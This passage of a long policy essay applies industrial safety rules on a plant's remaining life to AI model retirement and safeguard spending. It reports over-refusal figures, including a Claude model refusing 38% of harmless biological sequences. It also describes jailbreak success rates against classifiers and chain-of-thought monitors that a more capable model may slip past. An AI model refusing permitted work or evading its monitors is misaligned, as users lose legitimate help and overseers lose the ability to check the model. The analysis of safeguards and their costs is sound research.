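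France has extended this approach to newer reactors. In 2025 ASN's successor, ASNR, concluded that the 20 reactors of 1,300 megawatts could also run beyond their fourth reviews (World Nuclear News, *French regulator says 1300 MW units can operate beyond 40 years*). The rule seems to work well for an owner that wants ten or more years from a large fleet and can spread the engineering costs. For a single plant that needs only two more years, similar upgrades could cost more than the plant would earn.

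### The EU exempted power stations that agreed to close

The Large Combustion Plant Directive (2001/80/EC) limited emissions of sulphur dioxide, nitrogen oxides and dust from large power stations and industrial boilers. The limits for older plants applied from 2008. Meeting them could require expensive equipment to clean the exhaust gases, which an owner would be reluctant to buy for a plant near the end of its life.

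Article 4(4) let any of these owners avoid the new limits by declaring in writing, by 30 June 2004, that it would run the plant for no more than 20,000 hours from the start of 2008 and stop by the end of 2015. The owner then had to report each year how many hours it had used and how many were left.

Twenty thousand hours is about two years and three months of continuous running, or 28.5% of the eight years. The cap limited how much an owner could gain by staying open without the equipment. It also prevented an owner from declaring that an old plant would hardly run and then running it at full output until 2015.

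In Britain, the cap on hours often forced stations to close before the deadline. Cheap coal made running profitable in 2012, and Kingsnorth power station used up its hours and closed that December, three years early. Cockenzie and Didcot A followed in March 2013. Ironbridge, which had switched from coal to wood, ran until November 2015.

The exemption therefore did what ONR's condition is meant to do. Owners avoided the upgrade because their plants had a short remaining life, and something outside the owners' control kept it short. Owners lost production, and the country had to replace the electricity. People living nearby had to put up with dirtier exhaust gases during the plants' remaining operating hours.

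The Industrial Emissions Directive, which replaced the earlier directive, offered other plants a similar exemption, allowing up to 17,500 hours of operation between 2016 and 2023. A plant that had used the first exemption could not use the second. If it ran after 2015, it had to meet the stricter limits for newer plants, so an owner that decided to keep it open had to buy a better upgrade than the one it had avoided.

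Enforcement was weaker outside the EU. The Energy Community, which applies EU energy law in several neighbouring countries, offered plants 20,000 operating hours between 2018 and 2023. Montenegro's coal-fired power station at Pljevlja used up its hours around the end of 2020 and kept running. The Energy Community's secretariat opened a case against Montenegro in 2021, but the country still depended on the plant for much of its electricity. A plant may stay open past a closing date set in law if the government cannot do without it.

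A safety regulator would have to change this rule before adopting it, because a cap on operating hours limits total pollution but not the danger in any one hour. A plant with a serious explosion risk that received a similar exemption would still need a yearly risk limit, such as ONR's Basic Safety Level.

### The United States counts possible licence renewal

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can license a power reactor for up to 40 years and renew the licence for 20 years at a time. Most owners have applied for renewal, so a licence with eight years left is not good evidence that the reactor has only eight years left to run.

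US licence renewal differs from the French review. The NRC concentrates on whether the owner can manage ageing during the extra years, and the plant largely keeps its existing safety requirements. To impose a new requirement on existing reactors, the NRC normally has to show under its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, that the change would substantially increase protection and that the increase justifies the cost. It does not have to show this if the change is needed for adequate protection of the public.

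Remaining life affects the benefit here just as it does in an ALARP calculation. Under the NRC's regulatory analysis guidelines, NUREG/BR-0058, staff should take possible licence renewal into account, so the calculation can extend past the current licence's expiry date.

Suppose an upgrade costs $15 million and avoids $1 million of harm a year at a reactor with eight years left on its licence. The benefit is $8 million without renewal, so the upgrade fails a cost-benefit test, but a 20-year renewal raises the benefit to $28 million and the upgrade passes. If the analyst weights the extra 20 years by the probability of renewal, the upgrade passes when that probability is at least 35%.

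This deals with the problem at the first decision, before any years of protection have been lost. It also removes the owner's control over the forecast, because NRC staff do the analysis, whereas in Britain the operator usually does it.

Some reactors close early even after their licences are renewed. In February 2011 the NRC renewed the licence of the Kewaunee reactor in Wisconsin, allowing it to run until 2033, but its owner closed it in May 2013 because it was losing money. The NRC also renewed Vermont Yankee's licence in March 2011, and that plant closed at the end of 2014. An upgrade justified by 20 extra years of operation at either plant would have been mostly wasted.

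The American approach may also change. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance, with final rules due by November 2026. Counting a likely renewal would still make sense, but a new rule could change which upgrades the NRC has to justify and how it has to justify them.

### The same plant under each rule

The choice of rule matters a great deal to the company in HSE's chemical-plant example, which declares a five-year life but wants to extend it four times. The table shows when the company would fit its £60,000 measure under each rule, assuming that it does so as soon as it has to and that, for the American method, the analyst counts a full 20-year extension.

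| Rule | When the company fits the measure | Years people spend on the site without it |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic review that assumes ten more years | Never, because the limit is £37,100 | 25 |
| Consent for each extension | Only if the regulator makes it a condition | 5 to 25 |
| Upgrade in return for an extension | At the first extension | 5 |
| Exemption with a binding end | Never, because the plant closes | 5 |
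| Possible extension counted from the start | At the first decision | None |

Counting the extension from the start gives the best result here because the plant does run for 25 years. If it closed after five, the company would have spent £60,000 on a benefit worth £1,857. Requiring the upgrade only at the first extension avoids that mistake but leaves people unprotected for the first five years.

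An upgrade-for-extension rule can still require a disproportionately expensive measure. If the company wants only one five-year extension, the measure costs 32 times its benefit, well beyond HSE's usual factor of 10. A British regulator could not require it under the ALARP test unless it had reason to expect the plant to run longer. Parliament could create a separate duty to upgrade, but some plants would then close instead of running safely for a few more years.

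A binding exemption lets the company avoid the £60,000 by giving up the right to extend operation. ONR already offers something similar when it accepts a guaranteed shutdown date, but its periodic review guide does not bar an operator from giving a second guarantee after breaking the first.

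## How long AI models stay in service and who sets the end date

AI developers choose when to retire their models and can change the date later, much as EDF can with its reactors. In a sample of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most stayed available to business customers for 12 to 20 months. The developers removed several from their own apps much sooner. A developer can't set an end date for a model it has published for anyone to download.

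### Service lives of a sample of models

Developers usually offer a model to the public through a consumer app, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and to other companies through an application programming interface (API), which lets them connect their own software to the model.

The API dates in the table come from OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later version of the same list, from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and from Google's *Gemini deprecations* and its release notes. The final dates for Gemini 2.5 Pro come from a third-party copy of those notes, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Most app dates come from OpenAI's notices, but the date for o3 comes from The Decoder's *OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 Instant a readability upgrade*, and the date for Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from Hong's blog post *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*. If a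 model's technical name includes a date, the table uses it as the release date, though the public launch may have come a few days later.

| Model | Released | Notice of API retirement | Left the app | Leaves the API | Months in app | Months in API |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (first version) | 13 May 2024 | 22 Apr 2026 | 13 Feb 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 21 | 29 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 26 Aug 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 | 20 |
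| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 13 Feb 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 11 Mar 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 4 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | None yet | Oct 2026 | No date | 6 | Still running |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | Not listed | 19 Feb 2026 | – | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | Not listed | 15 Jun 2026 | – | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | Not listed | 5 Aug 2026 | – | 12 |
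| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 7 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 18 Feb 2026 | Not listed | 1 Jun 2026 | – | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 2 Nov 2026 | Not listed | 1 Dec 2026 | – | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 26 Feb 2026 | Not listed | 9 Mar 2026 | – | 4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | Not listed | 8 Oct 2026 | – | 2 |

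The median time in service is about 15 months in the API and 7 months in the app. These figures are rough because the sample is small and the app figure is based on six models, five of them from OpenAI.

A model usually stays in service for much longer than it remains its developer's newest model. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 14 weeks after GPT-5, but will have served GPT-5 through the API for 16 months by the time it retires the model. Google released a preview of Gemini 3 Pro five months after Gemini 2.5 Pro, then kept the older model running for another year. Estimating service life from how often a new model tops the rankings would therefore give a figure several times too low.

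### One model can have several end dates

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, as MacRumors' *OpenAI Debuts GPT-5.5 Claiming Agentic Coding and Research Gains* (2026) reported. On 14 October it announced it was retiring the model from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, but left API access unchanged, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. OpenAI's mid-November list included no API end date for GPT-5.5. The model's service life has therefore not ended, although ChatGPT users can no longer choose it.

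OpenAI removed GPT-4.5 from the API in July 2025 but, according to The Decoder, planned to keep it in ChatGPT until 27 June 2026, more than 11 months later.

A single name can also cover several versions, each with its own date. GPT-4o has four end dates:

- 13 February 2026 in ChatGPT
- 17 February 2026 for `chatgpt-4o-latest`, the API version that followed the one in ChatGPT
- 23 October 2026 for the original version from May 2024
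- 14 January 2027 for the versions from August and November 2024

Headlines about a model's retirement are easy to misread when its versions have different end dates. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* was correct for `chatgpt-4o-latest`, but developers could keep using other versions of GPT-4o for another 11 months.

Amazon and Google set their own retirement schedules for Claude, so Anthropic's dates do not apply on Amazon Bedrock or on the version of Claude that Google manages. Google's two services for its own models also follow different schedules. Google retired Gemini 3.7 Flash from its developer API on 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing it, but on 16 November Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed the model as supported for delayed jobs at a discount.

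A model's published end date applies to most users, but some customers can keep using the model after it. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, organisations can turn on selected older models in ChatGPT for a limited period. API customers may also be able to pay for dedicated computing capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date.

Retirement also affects a model's remaining users in different ways. A request to a retired Claude model fails, so the customer has to choose another. Google automatically sends requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026) reports that ChatGPT conversations that began on GPT-5.2 now continue on GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since begun retiring GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT too.

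### Notice periods

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it removes a generally available model from the API, and three months for specialised versions. It may retire preview models, which it offers for early testing, with as little as two weeks' notice. It can give less notice if safety or compliance requires it.

GPT-5 and o3 got exactly six months. The last versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 got only three, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, though both look like generally available models. OpenAI's list doesn't include a reason for the shorter period.

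ChatGPT users often get less warning. OpenAI announced in its *Model release notes* on 29 January 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. It gave 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3.

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. It gave 61 days for both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it seems to treat the minimum as the normal notice period.

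Google promises advance notice of a Gemini model's exact retirement date, but its list of retirements gives no minimum notice period. Google gave more than three months' notice for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 11 days for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It announced the retirement of Gemini 3.7 Flash on the same day it began redirecting requests. On Google Cloud, according to *Model versions*, Google announces a stable model's retirement date once it has released the next stable version, and blocks new access a month before that date.

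### Earliest dates and actual dates

Before they give notice, the three companies commit to very little. OpenAI normally gives no end date for an active model. Anthropic says it will retire a model "not sooner than" a certain date, usually a year after release. Google describes its listed shutdown dates as the earliest possible.

We can check some of these earliest dates against what happened. The Claude dates below come from an early 2026 version of Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, and the Gemini dates come from Google's *Gemini 弃用*, the December 2025 Chinese edition of its list.

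| Model | Earliest date given | Actual API retirement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | 5 August 2026 | None |
| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2026 | 15 June 2026 | 1 month |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 2 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | About 4 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
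| GPT-4 (first version) | 13 June 2024 | 26 March 2026 | 21 months |

Anthropic's earliest retirement dates have been fairly good forecasts, though Claude Haiku 4.5 was still active in early December 2026, seven weeks after its earliest date. Google's have been less accurate. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had about six months left until its earliest retirement date, but it ran for twelve. That is about the same proportional error as for the British reactors.

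An earliest date is a minimum, so these companies did not break a promise by serving a model for longer.

### Postponed and reversed retirements

Google changed its plans for Gemini 2.5 Pro several times. In spring 2026 Google Cloud moved the retirement date to 16 October. On 18 September Google limited the 2.5 models in its developer API to existing users, but said it would keep serving the models "until further notice". Forty-five days later it announced that from 1 December it would send requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

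Even a retirement date listed without the words "not before" can change. In May 2026 Google Cloud listed 2 October as the retirement date for its image model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. In September it postponed the date to 15 March 2027.

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down `code-davinci-002`, a model for writing software, three days later. OpenAI's list includes the model again with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024.

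The best-known reversal is that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many users objected, some because they had grown attached to the older model's manner, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, but its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirmed that the model would remain in the API.

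Reversals like this are easy because a model does not wear out. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are a computer file that works as well after ten years as on the first day. A model therefore has no technical limit on its remaining life like the one cracked graphite sets for a reactor. Anthropic retires old models to free computing capacity for new ones, so the end date is mainly an economic choice. A company with spare capacity could start serving an old model again.

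Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point. It acknowledges that retiring a model inconveniences users, stops researchers from comparing it with newer ones, and creates some risks to safety and possibly to the model's own welfare. Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave generally neutral answers about its retirement but asked for more support for users who valued particular models.

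Deleting every copy of a model's weights would make its retirement permanent, but Anthropic has promised to keep the weights. None of the three companies' published dates is binding in the way ONR requires a nuclear plant's end date to be. A retirement notice is still much better evidence of when a model will leave service than an earliest retirement date, because customers who receive a notice start moving their software to another model.

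### Open weights have no end date

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run them. Google does this with its Gemma models. It released Gemma 4 in April 2026 and also serves it through the Gemini API. Google can stop serving it at any time, but people who have downloaded the weights can keep running them on their own computers without contacting Google and pass copies to others.

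Other companies can also sell access to an open-weight model. Google Cloud, for example, serves a version of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Google decides when its service ends and could keep it running even if DeepSeek closed its own. Users can also adapt the weights and publish the result as a new model. By contrast, when OpenAI shuts down one of its API models, customers' adapted versions stop working the same day.

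The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own download page or change the licence for later versions, but neither step deletes the copies people already have. Use of the model probably declines as better ones appear, and some old models may become awkward to run on new hardware. Anyone estimating the model's remaining life would have to forecast how long people will keep using it, because the developer cannot set an end date.

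### The EU's deadline for older models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting an outside limit on how long a developer can serve an old model unchanged. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025. They include keeping technical documentation and publishing a summary of the training data, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. For models put on the market before 2 August 2025, Article 111(3) gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply.

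The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the Act in 2026 to postpone duties for high-risk AI systems, but it does not appear to have changed the 2027 date for older general-purpose models.

If a developer withdraws an older model from the EU market before the August 2027 deadline, the model never has to comply. Six models in the first table came out before August 2025: GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On current dates, all six will have left their developers' APIs by mid-January 2027, more than six months before the deadline. Whether a short service life should excuse a missing safeguard is a separate question from whether the Act requires one.

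GPT-5 came out five days too late to qualify for the transition period, so the duties applied to it from its release. They also applied to Claude Opus 4.1 from its release on 5 August 2025, unless it legally counts as a later version of Claude Opus 4.

The transition works a little like the EU's exemption for old power stations, because a developer can avoid the cost of compliance by retiring the model by 2 August 2027. But the developer does not have to declare in advance that it will retire the model, and the Act does not cap how much people use it in the meantime. A developer can therefore wait until shortly before the deadline to decide, though it has to comply if it keeps the model in service after that date.

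Google released Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 22 July 2025. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, on Google's developer forum, a customer points out that one Google service lists no shutdown date for the model while another lists 20 October 2026. If Google still offers the model in the EU through either service in August 2027, the duties will apply.

Withdrawal is harder to define for an open-weight model, because other sites might still offer copies after the developer removes its own download page. A developer that released such a model before August 2025 would be safer preparing the documents than relying on having retired the model.

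## Applying the remaining-life argument to AI safeguards

British law does not appear to contain an ALARP duty specific to AI models, so applying the remaining-life argument to them is mostly an analogy. The argument can be sound for a safeguard that works on only one model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests. It is much weaker for a filter that the developer can also use on the next model, because most of the risk moves with users to that model.

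### What the law and the research cover

The 1974 Act applies to AI at work. HSE expects employers whose use of AI affects workplace health and safety to assess the risks, including those from cyber attacks, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. It plans to publish new guidance on this in 2026/27. In its January board minutes, HSE (2026) also recorded that dutyholders have to identify and manage the risks in their workplaces, including those from AI.

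The Act also places a duty on anyone who designs or supplies articles for use at work. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Work and Pensions* reproduces a government answer confirming that this duty applies to AI software. The supplier has to develop tests good enough to show its product is safe.

Suppose a chemical company uses an AI model to draft instructions for isolating pipework, and an inspector suggests buying software that checks each draft against the plant's drawings. The model will be retired in two months, but that would not be a reasonable ground for refusing if the company intends to switch to the successor model, because a wrong instruction from that model could kill a worker just as easily.

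These duties fit less well when a stranger uses a chatbot to help build a weapon. The Act protects people other than employees, but the courts do not seem to have decided whether that makes a developer responsible for this kind of misuse.

Little research applies ALARP to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) discuss it in one paragraph of *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They note that the severity seems infinite if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe. They suggest ALARP as a solution, because a developer could deploy the model once the cost of further risk reduction became grossly disproportionate to its benefit. But they don't give a calculation, and an infinite harm would give an infinite spending limit whether the model had two months or two years left, so the remaining-life argument needs a finite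 estimate of harm.

*Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the principle to complex models in safety-critical engineering, such as neural networks and digital twins. This problem is narrower because an engineer usually knows the model's purpose and what could go wrong if its output is incorrect.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists ALARP among the established methods for deciding how much risk to accept. It finds that frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. It also describes cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety decisions where uncertainty is high and harms are hard to quantify. A real developer would therefore be much less sure of its figures than the following example suggests.

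### A £6 million safeguard

In an invented example, a developer plans to retire a model in two months. A new safeguard would cost £6 million to build and would prevent £200,000 of expected harm a month. With a disproportion factor of 10, each month of protection adds £2 million to the spending limit. The limit for two months is £4 million, so the developer can refuse the safeguard.

If the developer can carry the safeguard over to successors and use it for 24 months in all, the harm avoided is worth £4.8 million. The limit is then £48 million, so the developer has to build it. Because the harm avoided is worth only slightly less than the safeguard costs, any factor of 1.25 or more gives the same result.

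The safeguard is reasonably practicable if it has at least three months of use ahead of it. Most of the models sampled earlier stayed in their developers' APIs for 12 to 20 months. A developer that assessed the safeguard when it released such a model would have to build it, even if it worked only on that model. A short remaining life is therefore an argument against the safeguard only when the developer assesses it late in the model's life.

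Even then, it may not help much. HSE allows a factor of 3 for uncertain inputs, and £6 million is only 1.5 times £4 million. Unless the developer's figures were already cautious, the system would need to be within a month of retirement for the developer's refusal to be compelling.

A developer also needs a way to estimate the £200,000. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes one method. The developer chooses a type of attacker and a route to harm, tests how well its safeguards hold up, and converts the results into an estimate of expected harm. If it did this with and without the new safeguard, the difference between the two estimates would be the harm avoided.

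### Whether the model, the service or the safeguard has the "life"

The result depends on whether the developer counts the remaining life of one model or includes its successors. Closing a chemical plant ends the risk of an explosion there, except from any material left on the site. But when a developer retires a model, it usually moves users to a newer one, and someone who wanted help with a cyber attack can ask that model instead.

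| What has the "life" | Months of benefit counted | Spending limit | £6 million safeguard required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The current model | 2 | £4 million | No |
| The safeguard, if attackers make it useless after a year | 12 | £24 million | Yes |
| The service, including successor models | 24 | £48 million | Yes |

The developer should count the months in which people will be using the service and the safeguard will still work. If attackers learn to get round the safeguard after a year, it provides 12 months of benefit, even if the service lasts longer. If it works only on the current model, it provides two months of benefit.

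*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) separates the safety argument for a general-purpose model from the argument for the wider system in which people use it. This distinction is useful for sorting safeguards. The system argument covers controls such as monitoring and human oversight, most of which can stay in place when the developer changes the model.

The same answer follows from HSE's rule that only money the operator can't get back counts as a cost. If the safeguard lasts 24 months, the retiring model's last two months use up a twelfth of its life, or £500,000 of the £6 million. That is well below the two-month limit of £4 million. A developer should use either the longer benefit or the lower cost, because using both would count the carry-over twice.

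Carrying a safeguard over to a successor usually costs money. If three successors each need £1 million of adjustments, the total rises to £9 million, still far below £48 million.

### Filters, monitoring and account checks

Developers often put filters around a model instead of changing the model. An input classifier is a separate model that checks what the user sends, and an output classifier checks the reply as the main model writes it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained such filters for Anthropic using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the list and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

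In automated tests, a model with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreaks (attempts to get round its safeguards), compared with 14% without them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to answer users by 23.7%. They also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points, which would count against them as lost output would count against a retrofit at a plant.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, provide the best evidence that such filters can move between models. They tested the older input and output classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and a newer "exchange" classifier, which reads the reply together with the question, on Claude Opus 4. They doubted that the change of model affected the comparison much, because the whole system's resistance to attack depends mainly on the strength of the classifier. They also reused their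 standard input classifier as the exchange classifier, without special training.

The table compares four versions of the system. Its cost column combines the savings that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| System | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries | Running cost (older system = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 18.7 | 1 |
| Exchange classifier | 8.8 | 1.5 |
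| Cheap classifier first, stronger one for suspicious cases | 8.8 | About 0.3 |
| The same two stages with linear probes | Lowest of the four | Under 0.04 |

The test questions and rewards changed between some of the tests, so small differences in results mean little. Linear probes are simple classifiers applied to the main model's internal activity. Because that activity differs between models, a developer probably has to fit the probes again for each successor, though this should take little compute compared with training the model.

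*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running AI models, reports Anthropic's estimate that its classifiers now use roughly 1% of computing on Claude Opus 4 traffic. Because this cost recurs, whether it is justified depends on its size and not on the model's remaining life. Suppose the service in the example spends £10 million a month on computing, and a filter's only cost is running it. A filter that adds 23.7% costs £2.37 million a month, more than the £2 million that a month of protection justifies. One that adds 1% costs £100,000. If both prevent the same harm, the developer could refuse the expensive filter but would have to run the cheap one, however soon it planned to retire the model.

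OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes Safety Reasoner, a separate model that checks content against a written policy. OpenAI already uses this filter with GPT-5, ChatGPT Agent and the video generator Sora 2. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing. To save time, smaller classifiers first select the content for Safety Reasoner to review.

A developer may not need to build its own filter. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents two open-weight classifiers that check requests before they reach another model. The smaller classifier uses little enough compute to check every request, while the larger is slower but better at catching ambiguous requests. If a ready-made filter would be adequate, a £6 million estimate for a new one would be hard to defend.

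Monitoring may carry over less well to successor models. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring requirements cover tool-using training and evaluations for any sufficiently capable model, so they still apply after a particular model is retired. But some monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's Astra is much better than GPT-5.6 at completing tasks without this working, and better at controlling what it writes there. An unchanged monitor may therefore miss more on a successor. Running costs also matter. *Exstill* reports that OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside users and describes the computing cost as significant.

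Account checks should carry over to a new model most easily. If a developer verifies a customer's identity before allowing sensitive biology or cyber requests, that verification remains useful when the model changes. The developer may still need to change who gets access, because a more capable model could do more damage if misused.

### Refusals that developers have to train again

Developers also have to train each new model to refuse dangerous requests. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI* explains that OpenAI's main reasoning models learn its safety policies during training, whereas gpt-oss-safeguard reads the policy it receives at the time of use. OpenAI can reuse the written policies and probably many of the training examples, but it still has to train the new model and test whether the training worked.

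Models from one developer can differ a great deal in what they refuse. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports how three Claude models responded when asked to screen biological sequences:

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |

Training, filters or both may explain these differences. Either way, a developer can't assume that a successor will refuse what its predecessor refused.

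The remaining-life argument works better for this kind of safeguard. If the £6 million would pay for training that helps only the current model, two months of benefit do not justify it. The developer then has to consider the same training for the successor. If the successor will run for seven months, the spending limit is £14 million, so the developer has to do the training.

A developer that replaced its model every two months could refuse the training each time, and this would not necessarily be an abuse, because training 12 successive models would cost £72 million over two years, more than the £48 million limit for that period. A chemical plant that repeatedly extends its life is different, because one purchase at the start would have protected people throughout. The developer would still have to look for a filter that it could buy once and keep using with each new model.

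### How a new model resembles a new plant

A successor model is more like a new plant than an old plant with an extended life. The developer trains it, tests it and decides how to release it, and so can add safeguards without the difficulties of changing a working installation. EDF's reactors ran for decades before their owners could replace them, whereas an AI developer may release a successor within months.

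Developers have added safeguards with new releases. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes three cases from 2025. OpenAI activated extra protections for GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than any of its earlier models. Both companies did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the models had reached the relevant danger level. Google added protections for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think after an early warning about chemical and biological risk.

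Frequent replacement weakens the case for retrofitting an old model and strengthens the case for building the safeguard into the next one. The successor usually has a longer remaining operating life, and if it is more capable, the safeguard probably prevents more harm per month.

A new AI model can still inherit weaknesses from an earlier one. ONR lets an operator use an existing nuclear plant as the template for the next one, generally without reopening settled ALARP arguments, if the overall risks are low, the timescales are reasonable and the operator makes a suitable case. The operator must also apply any lessons from building and running the earlier plant. An AI developer would struggle to show that the risks were low if its new model had abilities that nobody had yet seen in use.

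Sharma and colleagues found a small example of a fault that several models could share. An error in the software around their test system let users receive up to 128 tokens, or pieces of text, after the output classifier had flagged the reply. A developer that reused the software would have had the same fault with its next model.

Developers may also judge a new model against the previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that when the baseline keeps moving, the total risk can grow without anyone noticing. If each model raises the risk by 10% over the previous one, ten replacements multiply it by about 2.6, although no single increase looks large. A developer that first refused a safeguard as too expensive might find its cost well within the limit after those ten replacements, but only if it recalculated the total risk.

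### When the harm happens

The £200,000 example assumes that the safeguard prevents the same amount of harm every month. A new model might do most of its damage soon after release, when attackers are exploring it and others have not yet prepared for what it can do. Later, competitors may release similar models without the safeguard, so restricting this one prevents less harm.

Suppose the safeguard would avoid £800,000 of harm in the first month and half the previous month's amount in each later month. Over a long service life this adds up to about £1.6 million, so the limit at release is £16 million and the £6 million safeguard passes. After two months, only £400,000 of avoidable harm remains, so the limit falls to £4 million and the safeguard fails, even if the model will run for another year.

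A developer could therefore create its own excuse by delaying the decision. Late life-extension studies for old plants raise the same problem, but for AI safeguards the opportunity can pass in weeks.

The harm could also grow with time. Cunningham and colleagues note that attackers typically develop new ways round defences that once worked. A model's safeguards can lose their effect as people share successful attacks, even though the model itself does not corrode. Developers and regulators would need monthly incident records to know which pattern was more common, and this may well differ between cyber attacks, fraud and weapons.

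Some harm can also continue after the developer shuts the model down. A person can keep the weapon instructions they obtained from it, and malicious software can go on spreading. The developer should count this later harm in the month when the model gives the help, because that is when the safeguard could have prevented it. In the example, the £200,000 for a month of use has to include damage that appears years later.

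Protection against theft of the model's weights is needed for even longer. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its retired models, so a thief could steal and run one after customers had lost access. The remaining life for that safeguard runs until the developer destroys its copies or the model stops being dangerous.

### The developer's case for waiting

A developer might have a good reason not to add a safeguard to a model in its last two months. Suppose the same engineers would add the safeguard to the old model and then to its successor, and the work on the old model takes a month. The old model then gets one month of protection, worth £2 million after applying the factor of 10, but the successor gets its safeguard a month later. If the successor has more users and the safeguard would avoid £500,000 of harm a month there, the delay loses £5 million of protection on the same basis.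 Leaving the old model alone is therefore safer, even before counting the cost of the work.

Safeguard designs may also improve. The newer classifiers in the table cost less than 4% as much to run as the older pair and resisted attacks better. A developer that spends heavily on a poor filter for a model about to be retired may regret it when a better filter appears.

The engineering argument is reasonable, and ONR accepts that problems with prioritisation can sometimes count as "time" or "trouble". But the argument assumes that the developer will release the successor before the safeguard is ready. If the developer held back the release instead, the month's delay would cost it income without exposing the successor's users to the risk. The lost income would count as a cost, so the developer could argue about the amount but could no longer claim that waiting was simply the safer option.

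The argument also depends on the retirement date. If the old model stays in service for one extra month, the limit rises to £6 million, the cost of the safeguard. Models often stay in service past their earliest retirement dates, so a developer should use the expected life, allowing for delays to the successor, rather than the shortest life it can announce.

The developer also has to consider cheaper measures in the meantime, such as limiting the old model to existing customers, turning off a risky feature or blocking a narrow class of requests. If one of these would cost £500,000, including lost business, and halve the expected harm, the developer has to do it, because the limit for two months is £2 million. The developer could also retire the old model early and redirect users to one that already has the safeguard. This would remove the risk from the old model, perhaps at little cost, an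 option that the owner of an oil platform rarely has.

Waiting for a better design can use up most of a model's life. According to *Exstill*, Anthropic deployed its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Cunningham and colleagues described the much cheaper system in January 2026. If Anthropic had waited for that paper, Opus 4 would have run without classifiers for about eight of its 13 months in the API. The researchers attacked the older system and found some of the weaknesses they later fixed, so waiting might also have delayed the improvement.

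### Plant rules that could apply to models

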